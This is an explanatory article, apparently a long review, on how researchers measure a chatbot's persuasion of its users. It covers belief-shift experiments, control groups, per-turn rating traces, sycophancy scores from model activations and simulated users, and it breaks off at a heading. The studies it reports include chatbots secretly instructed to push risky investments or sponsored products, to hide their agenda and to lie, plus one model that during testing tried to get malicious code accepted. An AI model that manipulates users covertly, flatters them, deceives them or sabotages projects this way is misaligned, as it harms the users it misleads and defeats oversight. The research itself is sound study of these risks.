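# Measuring how much a chatbot persuades its users during a conversation

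## What it means for a chatbot to influence its user

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, in writing or aloud. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. People consult chatbots about money, health, work and relationships, and the replies can change what they believe and choose. Researchers have developed several ways to measure that change, and a few have built displays that show users a measurement during the conversation.

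In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let people ask a chatbot everyday questions such as "Should I start investing?" Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden commercial aim. Before and after the conversation, each person rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how far they believed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) set up a similar chatbot to nudge people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing their money, and instructed it never to reveal that it had an agenda. Such a conversation looks like advice to the user. During it, the chatbot may say that few people are doing this yet and that now is the time to get in.

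A meter beside this chat could plot the user's own rating of the statement about risky investments as it changes. It could also tag each reply that uses a manipulative technique and highlight the phrase, as the interface of Smith and colleagues does; their interface also summarises the share of replies in which the chatbot used at least one such technique. It could show how strongly the model is currently inclined towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Or it could show an estimate of how strongly the user and chatbot have been influencing each other since the conversation began. Any of these could be labelled "influence", but they measure different things, and only the rating comes from asking the user what they believe.

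### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of the terms. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) defines it as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. This is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe what the same person would have done, believed or felt without the chatbot.

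Persuasion means changing a person's beliefs or choices through communication, whether or not anyone intended the change. The word usually implies intent, but *Artificial Influence* (2023) drops that requirement for AI systems. In one of its cases, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced while talking to the model that it was sentient, although Google had not intended to convince anyone of this.

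Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, so that the person cannot weigh it. A chatbot that recommends shares and lays out the expected returns, fees and chance of loss is persuading openly. If it has a hidden sales target and tells a hesitant user that hesitation shows a lack of commitment, it is manipulating. Real conversations often contain both. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

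Research groups define persuasion differently. Shen and colleagues define it as open advocacy and contrast it with manipulation, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues count both manipulation and appeals to reason and evidence as forms of persuasion. The broader definition suits measurement better, because a ten-point rise in a rating looks the same whether manipulation or reasoned argument caused it. Researchers also dispute where legitimate influence ends, but slider ratings cannot resolve that question.

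Gausen divides a system's capacity to influence people into three capabilities:

- Deception is the capability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically.
- Persuasion, in a narrower sense than the one above, is the capability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions.
- Relationship-seeking is the capability to produce replies that encourage users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions.

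Deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking often work together. A chatbot may lie to win a user over, or use rapport to make an argument more convincing. But the institute has studied them separately. It studied deception in games that rewarded people for keeping information from an AI partner, persuasion in conversations with 77,000 people, and relationship-seeking in a month-long trial with 3,500. In that trial, people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Asking them to rate their beliefs on a slider would probably have missed this, since people can return to a chatbot more and more often without changing their minds about any statement on a questionnaire.

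This division is not settled even within the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* puts overt persuasion, deception and manipulation under one heading, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems under another, and "imperceptible influence", meaning subtle steering for commercial or political ends, under a third. The investment chatbot fits best under the third heading. In Gausen's scheme, it would count as persuasion, and also as deception if it lies about the risk.

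### Drift in the chatbot and change in the user

Belief shift is a user's rating of a statement after a conversation minus their rating before it. If someone rated their belief in the statement about risky investments at 35 before the conversation and 50 after, their belief shift is +15. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how the chatbot behaves over a conversation, such as becoming more flattering. It builds up over turns, each of which is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) point out in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that users easily miss drift because they judge the model's state from the surface of its text, and its tone can stay the same while its underlying disposition changes.

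Drift in a chatbot's behavior and change in its user's beliefs can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A chatbot with a standing instruction to sell risky products may behave the same way from its first reply to its last and still change the user's beliefs a great deal. Another chatbot may gradually start flattering its user over thirty turns, while the user finds the flattery tiresome and keeps the opinions they started with.

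Measuring drift in a chatbot's manner is different from measuring shifts in its user's beliefs. Karny and colleagues had 246 people predict a chatbot's behaviour and then evaluate what they had observed. A good score on that task means that the person understood the chatbot, but it is not evidence of whether the chatbot changed their mind about anything. Shen and colleagues collected belief ratings at the start and end of the conversation but did not measure whether the chatbot's manner changed in between. Drift may well cause belief shift, but showing this requires measuring both in the same conversations. Until someone has done this for a given product, a steady drift display should not reassure users that their beliefs haven't changed.

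### Why users have trouble seeing it

A chatbot conversation is private, so other people can't see it and object, as they can with a billboard or television advertisement. El-Sayed and colleagues note that humans review only a small fraction of the vast number of these conversations. They add that a chatbot can adjust its strategy to what the user has just written and, over a long conversation, influence the user in steps too small to notice. Nobody else receives the same replies, so the user has nothing to compare them with.

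A chatbot's steering also comes mixed with real help. Users can scroll past sponsored results on a search page, but in a chat the same model answers the question, picks the products and decides how to describe them, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) observe in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Across two experiments, they secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose one. Among people whose chatbot actively promoted those books, 22.3% said afterwards that they had noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. People mainly had trouble noticing the bias, since most of those who perceived it in the openly promoting chatbot could pick out the promoted books. A "Sponsored" label made little difference to what people chose.

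Other evidence is more indirect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, raises a concern for designers that users may not easily distinguish a chatbot's engagement with their reasoning from techniques for maintaining rapport. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people found a chatbot built to shift their moral judgements roughly as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot, and infers from this that they were unaware of the influence. That inference is generous, because people can like a chatbot and still suspect it of trying to persuade them.

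Users sometimes notice covert influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it an opening. Openings were rare and the chatbot barely changed opinions, but participants still noticed what it was doing. Outsiders have an advantage over users because they can send a chatbot the same prompts month after month and check whether its answers become political. Crude steering is also easier to notice. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface on 12 people, the chatbot was often so pushy that participants recognised its intent unaided, and the team made it subtler for the main experiment. A meter is most useful to someone like the participant who felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

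### Four kinds of signal

A measurement tool can use users' reports, the transcript, the model's internal activity, or how such signals change together over time. Whichever it uses, researchers still have to infer something from what they observe.

User reports are ratings on a slider, which researchers usually collect before and after the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked for a rating after every chatbot message. This yields a belief trajectory, the series of one user's ratings of one statement. Researchers have to infer from the ratings what the user believes and whether the chatbot changed it. These inferences can be wrong because some people give the answer they think the researcher wants, and people also reconsider things on their own.

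Researchers therefore use a control group, made up of people assigned at random to a comparable experience without the influence under test. The meaning of the comparison depends on what the control group does. In the study by Moore and colleagues, control participants might rate the claim that social media make people stupid while chatting about whether dogs are better than cats. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison measures how much influence a chatbot adds beyond that of one-sided reading material.

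Researchers can use a control group to draw conclusions about average shifts, but individual shifts vary widely around the average. This variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. If half of a group moves up 25 points and the other half moves down 19, the mean shift is +3 and the standard deviation is 22. If everyone moves up 3 points, the mean shift is still +3, but the standard deviation is zero. Shen and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 22 points in their 1,035 conversations. A meter reading of +15 for one user is therefore well within the ordinary variation and cannot, on its own, show that the chatbot caused the shift.

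Researchers can study a transcript without interrupting the user. A tactic detector, a program that labels replies containing techniques such as flattery or false authority, can process each reply as it appears. Using these labels to measure influence assumes that the label is correct and that the technique affected this user. To check the second assumption, researchers compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's belief shift from the transcript, the statement and the initial rating. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so even the best predictions accounted for only about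 a fifth. Detectors of manipulative language did much worse. Smith and colleagues avoided wrong labels by taking the tags in their interface from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an ordinary user's tool could not do.

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text. Karny and colleagues averaged the activations from replies that showed a trait such as sycophancy, did the same for replies that showed its opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The behavioural score is how far the model's current state lies along that direction, and it can be computed before the model writes its reply. The score is useful because a model may be giving in to the user's bias even when its reply shows no sign of it. For example, an investor who has clearly made up their mind could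 receive an answer that sounds balanced but leaves out the one risk they did not want to hear about. The score only measures activations, so researchers have to test whether the direction represents sycophancy and whether the score predicts what the model will do. Any conclusion about the user's beliefs would require a further inference. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed commercial chatbots don't have, so Karny and colleagues ran an openly available model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, themselves.

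The remaining approach uses the order of messages in time. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. A language model labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and these labels, including any errors, are the observed data. From them, Mehta and colleagues inferred latent states, which are amounts of influence that can't be observed directly and that jump after each delusional message and then fade. They estimated these for the chatbot's effect on the user, the user's effect on the chatbot, and the effect of each on its own later messages. If the chatbot's past messages improve the prediction of what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own past messages predict, that is evidence of influence. It isn't proof, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, because something outside the conversation may be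 driving both sides. The model also captures the user's conviction only through what the user typed, and people type things they only half believe.

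## Measuring belief change against a control group

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment in which people rate a statement before and after a conversation. Political scientists used it to study advertisements and canvassers before chatbots. Gausen calls such trials the gold standard for measuring influence, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context.

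### From two ratings to one effect

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Each participant first rated one of ten positions on UK policy. The rating was the average of three answers on scales from 0 to 100, which is steadier than a single answer. Participants were then randomly assigned either to a persuader or to a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The conversations were typed and usually lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

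When a persuader argues against a statement, success means a lower rating, so researchers sign the belief shift towards the persuader's side:

*s* = *d* × (rating after − rating before)

Here *d* is +1 if the persuader argued for the statement and −1 if the persuader argued against it. Someone who drops from 70 to 55 after a chatbot argued against the statement has a belief shift of −15 and a signed shift of +15. Without the sign, a chatbot that successfully moved half its users up and the other half down would appear to have had no effect. The estimated effect is then a difference between two averages:

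effect = average *s* in the persuaded group − average *s* in the control group

Control participants have no persuader, so when the direction of persuasion varies from person to person, researchers assign each control participant the direction a persuader would have taken.

Subtracting the control group's change is necessary because people's ratings vary even when nobody tries to persuade them. A person may put the slider at 62 on Monday and 57 on Friday without having thought about the subject in between. Most of this variation cancels out in a large group, but some of it does not. Suppose a chatbot argues against whatever view each participant expressed at the start. Someone who expressed strong support on an unusually enthusiastic day will probably give a milder answer next time, even without a chatbot, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Because the chatbot argued against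 that support, the change would look like persuasion. A control group with the same starting views changes by the same amount for this reason, so the subtraction removes the effect. It also removes the effect of any news that reached both groups between the two ratings.

A control group only partly corrects for participants who give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just spent 14 minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess the purpose of the second rating far more easily than someone who chatted about a neutral topic. Any extra change in ratings made to please the researchers is then counted as persuasion.

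Researchers usually fit a statistical model instead of subtracting by hand. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each person's later rating from their earlier rating, the policy issue, the number of conversations they had already had in the study, and their group. The coefficient for the group is the estimated effect. Their model also allows for differences between individual persuaders, because twenty conversations with one debater provide less information about debaters in general than one conversation with each of twenty debaters.

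Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out, because those who leave a conversation may be the ones who resented the argument. In these trials, between 3.5% and 5.0% of the matched participants never gave a final answer, and in two of the four trials that share differed between groups. AI's lead remained above zero when the researchers recalculated it under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

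### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

The four trials ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For the policy issues, the researchers instructed the models to persuade mainly by providing information. The researchers gave most of the human persuaders considerable help. One group consisted of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

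| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Across the first two trials, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, while the most persuasive human moved them by an estimated 9.9.

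The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote and how fast. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

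Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of claims explains much of AI's advantage. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Averages nearly always fit a pattern more closely than individual conversations do, so we can infer little from this figure about how predictable any one person was. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Accuracy seems to have mattered less than quantity. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at detecting which persuaders had made things up. We therefore can't tell from a belief shift whether the person moved towards the truth.

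The fourth trial measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. They talked to an AI, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or, in the control group, to a chatbot about a neutral topic. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The difference between the two was 14.7 pence, though the paper's first version reported 10.8, the figure Clark (2026) gives in *Import AI 462*. Unlike moving a slider, donating costs participants money, so politeness is a less convincing explanation here. Still, the most they could lose was a pound they had just received. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much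 participants gave.

The attitude changes faded too. The researchers recontacted participants from the first three trials five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their views again. In that group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or telling researchers what they want to hear can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points are real persuasion. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or polite answers that participants later stopped giving, and the follow-up data can't show which.

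Other experiments have also found large immediate effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The seven models tested were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models. Participants' views moved about 10 points on average compared with a control group.

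### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment in which participants chose their own topics. Researchers at Columbia and Yale built an AI assistant with web search, voice and file upload, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

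The first group, of 1,106 people, kept the unmodified assistant for another eight weeks. For a second group of 1,422, the researchers added a hidden instruction telling the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to every person. The instruction limited the argument to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The remaining 632 people used the unmodified assistant for the eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups had a conversation about autumn instead.

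The researchers reported effects in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how widely people's attitudes differ. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, or about half a point. These effects correspond to swings of 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert effect is close to the smallest the experiment could detect. Its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, and the 1-point swing on its own could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no clear sign of one building up.

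The 0.034 is the effect of the hidden instruction. The comparison groups used the same assistant without that instruction, so the subtraction removes any effect the unmodified assistant has on people's views on basic income.

The effect was probably small because the covert argument often failed to reach people, not because the models were weak. In a separate experiment with 1,000 paid participants, the same two models had shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. In this study, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income after five weeks. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

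The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains why the overall effect, 0.034, is so much smaller than 0.36. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who had such a conversation because of it, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07. That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of 0.36. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their beliefs changed no more.

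The covert message was also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People in the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while those in the covert group had often seen the message some time before the survey. Among respondents who had given the assistant an opportunity to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 for each person the message reached. These respondents used the assistant differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the rapid fading of effects in the trials with expert persuaders.

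The researchers didn't measure how long the 0.36 effect lasted. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. The overt chatbot was also much more obviously trying to persuade, which gave participants more reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The tenfold gap therefore probably overstates the difference in lasting belief change, although the overt conversation was clearly the stronger treatment.

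An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion can work when people are already talking about the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefit mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

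### Why large laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

A laboratory experiment measures how much people's beliefs change when they have a persuasive conversation. Everyday influence also depends on how often such conversations happen and how much of the change lasts, which the experiment either fixes in advance or doesn't measure. A 10-point effect in the laboratory could therefore correspond to a large change in a population or almost none.

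Simon thinks persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is the hard part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use these models, so their effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, says that AI "probably" does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but that this is surprisingly difficult to know. Linch also counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and capturing attention as persuasion, and two slider ratings, one before and one after a single conversation, test very little of that.

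The missing evidence supports Tadepalli's case against very large effects, since a technology that routinely moved votes by 21 points would be hard to overlook. But it is only weak evidence against small effects, because there is no control group outside an experiment. Even with 2,566 people in its final comparison, the field experiment barely detected a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. In a real campaign, an effect of that size would be indistinguishable from other influences on opinion, but it could still matter in a close election.

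The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. It also describes a model that, during testing, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute acknowledges that these examples do not show how effective such attempts at influence are.

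One objection to the field experiment is its choice of topic. The researchers picked basic income because few people hold firm views on it and it touches on many everyday subjects, so they would expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue. But political conversations are rare. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, while 4.5% were everyday questions about money and work. The experiment offers little reassurance about commercial steering, where a customer who asks which book to buy or whether to invest has already raised the subject. In the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with a search engine.

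Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which people may use an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an effect. The field data give no evidence that they do, since the weekly surveys showed no build-up and extra persuasive conversations made no visible difference. However, the amount of persuasion was small, so these results may not apply to a company willing to argue at length in every relevant conversation. Such a company could also lose users, since even the restrained version left people slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it.

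The objection about relationships is harder to answer. The persuaders in the expert trials were strangers to the people they talked to, and participants in the field experiment had used their assistant for only four weeks when it began covertly trying to persuade them. Those who already trusted it shifted their beliefs by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In the month-long companionship trial that Gausen describes, people became most attached to chatbots that were moderately relationship-seeking. Neither the expert trials nor the field experiment tested how much a chatbot could change the beliefs of someone with that kind of attachment to it.

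### Why a group effect is not a reading for one user

A persuasion meter beside a chat would have to measure the effect on one user, but we can learn little about one person from a group average.

Suppose that 1,000 people discuss investing with a chatbot that favours risky shares, while a control group of 1,000 others chat about something neutral. On average, the investing group moves 11 points towards favouring risky shares and the control group moves 3, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The estimated effect is 11 − 3 = 8 points. Its standard error, the typical error due to chance, is the square root of (20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 10 points, so the chatbot clearly moved the investing group's average.

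One user in the chatbot's group went from 35 to 50, a shift of 15 points. We can't tell exactly how much of this shift the chatbot caused. Subtracting the control group's average shift of 3 points leaves 12, but this user might have moved by a quite different amount without the chatbot. If the control group's shifts follow a bell curve, about 27% of its members rose 15 points or more, and nine in ten moved somewhere between −30 and +36. If this user resembles a random member of that group, the chatbot's effect could plausibly be anywhere from −21 to +45 points. A negative effect would mean that the user would have risen further without the chatbot.

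Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. Having 4,000 people in each group would halve the standard error, but the standard deviation of individual shifts would stay at 20. The same group results could also come from different effects on individuals. The chatbot may add exactly 8 points to everyone, in which case this user would have moved 7 points without it. Or how far a person moves with the chatbot may be unrelated to how far they would have moved without it. The chatbot would then push about 39% of people away from the side it argues for and move the others far enough toward it to keep the average at 8. Both cases would produce the same distribution of ratings in each group, and each person has only one of the two conversations, so no amount of data from this design can show which is true.

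Researchers can calculate a separate average for people who resemble the user. In the expert trials, for example, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were initially relatively opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those relatively in favour. These are still averages, with plenty of variation within each group.

A very large shift is stronger evidence of persuasion. In the invented example, only about 2 in 1,000 control participants would move 60 points or more, so if a user moved that far after talking to the chatbot, there would be good reason to suspect the chatbot was responsible. But among a million users, about 2,000 would move that far for other reasons. Asking for ratings during the conversation can show when a user's belief changed, but not what changed it.

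## Asking users for their beliefs after every turn

Two users can end a conversation with the same belief shift but get there differently. Suppose both start at 35 on the statement about risky investments and end at 50. One jumps to 62 after the chatbot's first reply and then slides back, while the other stays at 35 until the last reply. A researcher who compares only the ratings before and after the conversation would record +15 for both. With ratings in between, the researcher would know which replies to examine and would see that the first user was already moving back when the conversation ended.

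Moore and colleagues built a web platform called PersuasionTrace to collect such ratings. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the chatbot, and at the end. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5, argued for the statement if the first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. Its replies were limited to 300 characters, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

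The experiment produced 255 completed conversations, one per person. In 32 of them, people discussed standard statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" by typing, and in 24 they did so aloud. Another 106 people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. All three groups moved significantly further towards the chatbot's side than a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. But the control group had only nine people, and Moore and colleagues filled some groups at different times instead of assigning everyone at random from one pool. The comparison shows that the platform can detect persuasion, but it gives little information about the size of the effect, which the much bigger trials with control groups measure far better.

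### People who barely moved and people who moved early

The remaining 84 people all discussed the statement about social media, and Moore and colleagues used their ratings to look for typical belief trajectories. They split the people into two groups using k-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups with similar members. The 44 people in one group barely changed their ratings, shifting towards the chatbot's side by an average of 0.039, or about 4 points on the slider. The other 40 shifted by an average of 0.437, or about 44 points. Most of that shift came early, and these people then moved part of the way back before settling.

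The average shift across all 84 is about 23 points, which is far from either group's average. If the early peak is real, a rating at the end also doesn't show how far people had moved a few minutes earlier.

This result is tentative, partly because k-means returns two groups whenever a researcher asks for two, even if people vary along a smooth range. Moore and colleagues say that overall movement largely drives the split, and that they would need more data to distinguish subtler differences in timing. All the trajectories concern a single statement, and 54 of the 84 people started at 65 or higher on it. People with higher starting ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot, perhaps partly because they had more room to fall.

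Regression to the mean could also produce some of the early jump, since it would appear at the very next rating. A similar effect could explain the drift back, because people whose early ratings happened to overshoot are more likely to end up in the group with large shifts, and their later ratings will probably be less extreme. Running the same analysis on a large control group with similar starting ratings would show how much of either pattern appears without persuasion, but nine people are too few for that.

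### Logic, emotion and authority

Moore and colleagues also examined which kinds of argument persuaded people. They had a language model score each of the chatbot's messages from 0 to 2 for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were attempts to build the speaker's credibility, for example by claiming professional experience. They then checked whether people's beliefs shifted more in conversations with more of each appeal, adjusting for each person's initial belief.

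| Data | Logic | Emotion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people, standard statements | No clear association | No clear association | Smaller shifts (p = 0.048) |
| 750 dialogues from an earlier debate experiment | No clear association | No clear association | Less persuasion (p = 0.031) |
| 84 people, social media statement | No clear association | More often in the large-shift group (p = 0.043) | No clear association |

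The result for authority is better supported than the one for emotion because it appears in two separate datasets, but it is still weak. Among the 32 people, the estimates for authority and logic were nearly the same (−0.097 and −0.091), yet only the estimate for authority was statistically significant, and barely so. The result for emotion appears in only one dataset and is also barely significant. Moore and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory.

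The direction of cause is also unclear, because a chatbot may start claiming expertise after it has failed to persuade a user. Ratings after every message let a researcher check whether the appeal to authority came before or after the belief changed. But this analysis averaged the scores over each conversation and compared them with an overall outcome, which discarded the timing. A better test would assign the style of argument at random.

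### A simulated user with linked beliefs

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. Moore and colleagues suspected that these simulated users don't change their beliefs as people do, and used their trajectories to build and test an alternative.

Its core is a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements with probabilities attached, joined by arrows that specify how the truth of one changes the probability of another. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. Moore and colleagues built networks for 27 statements. One language model proposed four linked beliefs for each statement. Another estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to hold each combination of them. After removing links that did no work, they had about three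 and a half linked beliefs per statement. The simulated user then goes through three steps each time the chatbot sends a message:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. It records which beliefs each claim bears on, which side it supports and how strongly, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs. A claim has more force if it is more relevant, or if it uses the style of argument to which this simulated user is susceptible. The change then passes along the arrows to the statement under discussion.
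3. A language model writes the user's next message, based on the updated probabilities, the claims and the conversation so far.

In the second step, the model scores a claim's support for the persuader's side as *p*, from 0 to 1, and the program converts this to *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5), so that 0 means neutral. If *f* is the claim's force, a supporting claim multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu*, and an opposing claim divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*|. For example, a claim with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.35 multiplies the odds by 1.28, which raises a belief from 50% to about 56%. If the statement is 66% likely when that belief is true and 34% likely when it is false, the statement's probability rises only from 50% to 52%. One argument about one linked belief therefore moves this user a little, and larger shifts require several arguments.

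Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the ratings after each turn, and score how human the user seemed, from 0 to 100. The network-based user averaged 81 and real people averaged 80. An ordinary language model playing the user scored about 65, as did one that was given a description of the network in its prompt but no rule for updating it.

A score from a language model shows what that model classifies as human, which may differ from what people do. Here the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the simulated user's replies, so it might favour text that looks familiar. That could help explain why the simulated user scored as high as real people. It is less likely to explain the gap of about 16 points between the simulated users, if they all used the same model. The score is therefore reasonable evidence that the update rule makes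 conversations look more natural, but poor evidence that the simulated user is as humanlike as a real person.

The network-based user's advantage nearly disappears on the harder test of predicting what particular people went on to believe. Moore and colleagues started each simulated user from a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of other people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network-based user and 0.145 for both alternatives. Using another person's outcome as the prediction gave an error of 0.151, which is not hard to beat because one person's outcome is an unreliable predictor of another's. Moore and colleagues treat the comparison as a pilot.

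Their best evidence is how badly the ordinary simulated users behave. They tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true", or "false", followed by the statement. It moved the ordinary simulated users more than GPT-5 did, while the network-based user moved less. In a comparison of six persuaders, including current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the repeater came first or second against the ordinary simulated users and last against the network. No real participants faced the repeater, but they seem unlikely to have found it more convincing than nearly every leading model. The ordinary simulated users could also respond unevenly to opposing arguments. One that had the network in its prompt went from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the vote, but didn't move at all when it started at 99% and GPT-5 argued the opposite.

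A simulated person can also look accurate by copying earlier answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompts included each respondent's answers to six questions from the year before. All three models repeated those answers exactly for every respondent with a valid earlier answer. Real people's average answers had barely changed over the year, so the predictions looked excellent. In a persuasion test, copying the first rating would likewise do well for everyone whose rating doesn't change.

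### Four conversations over four weeks

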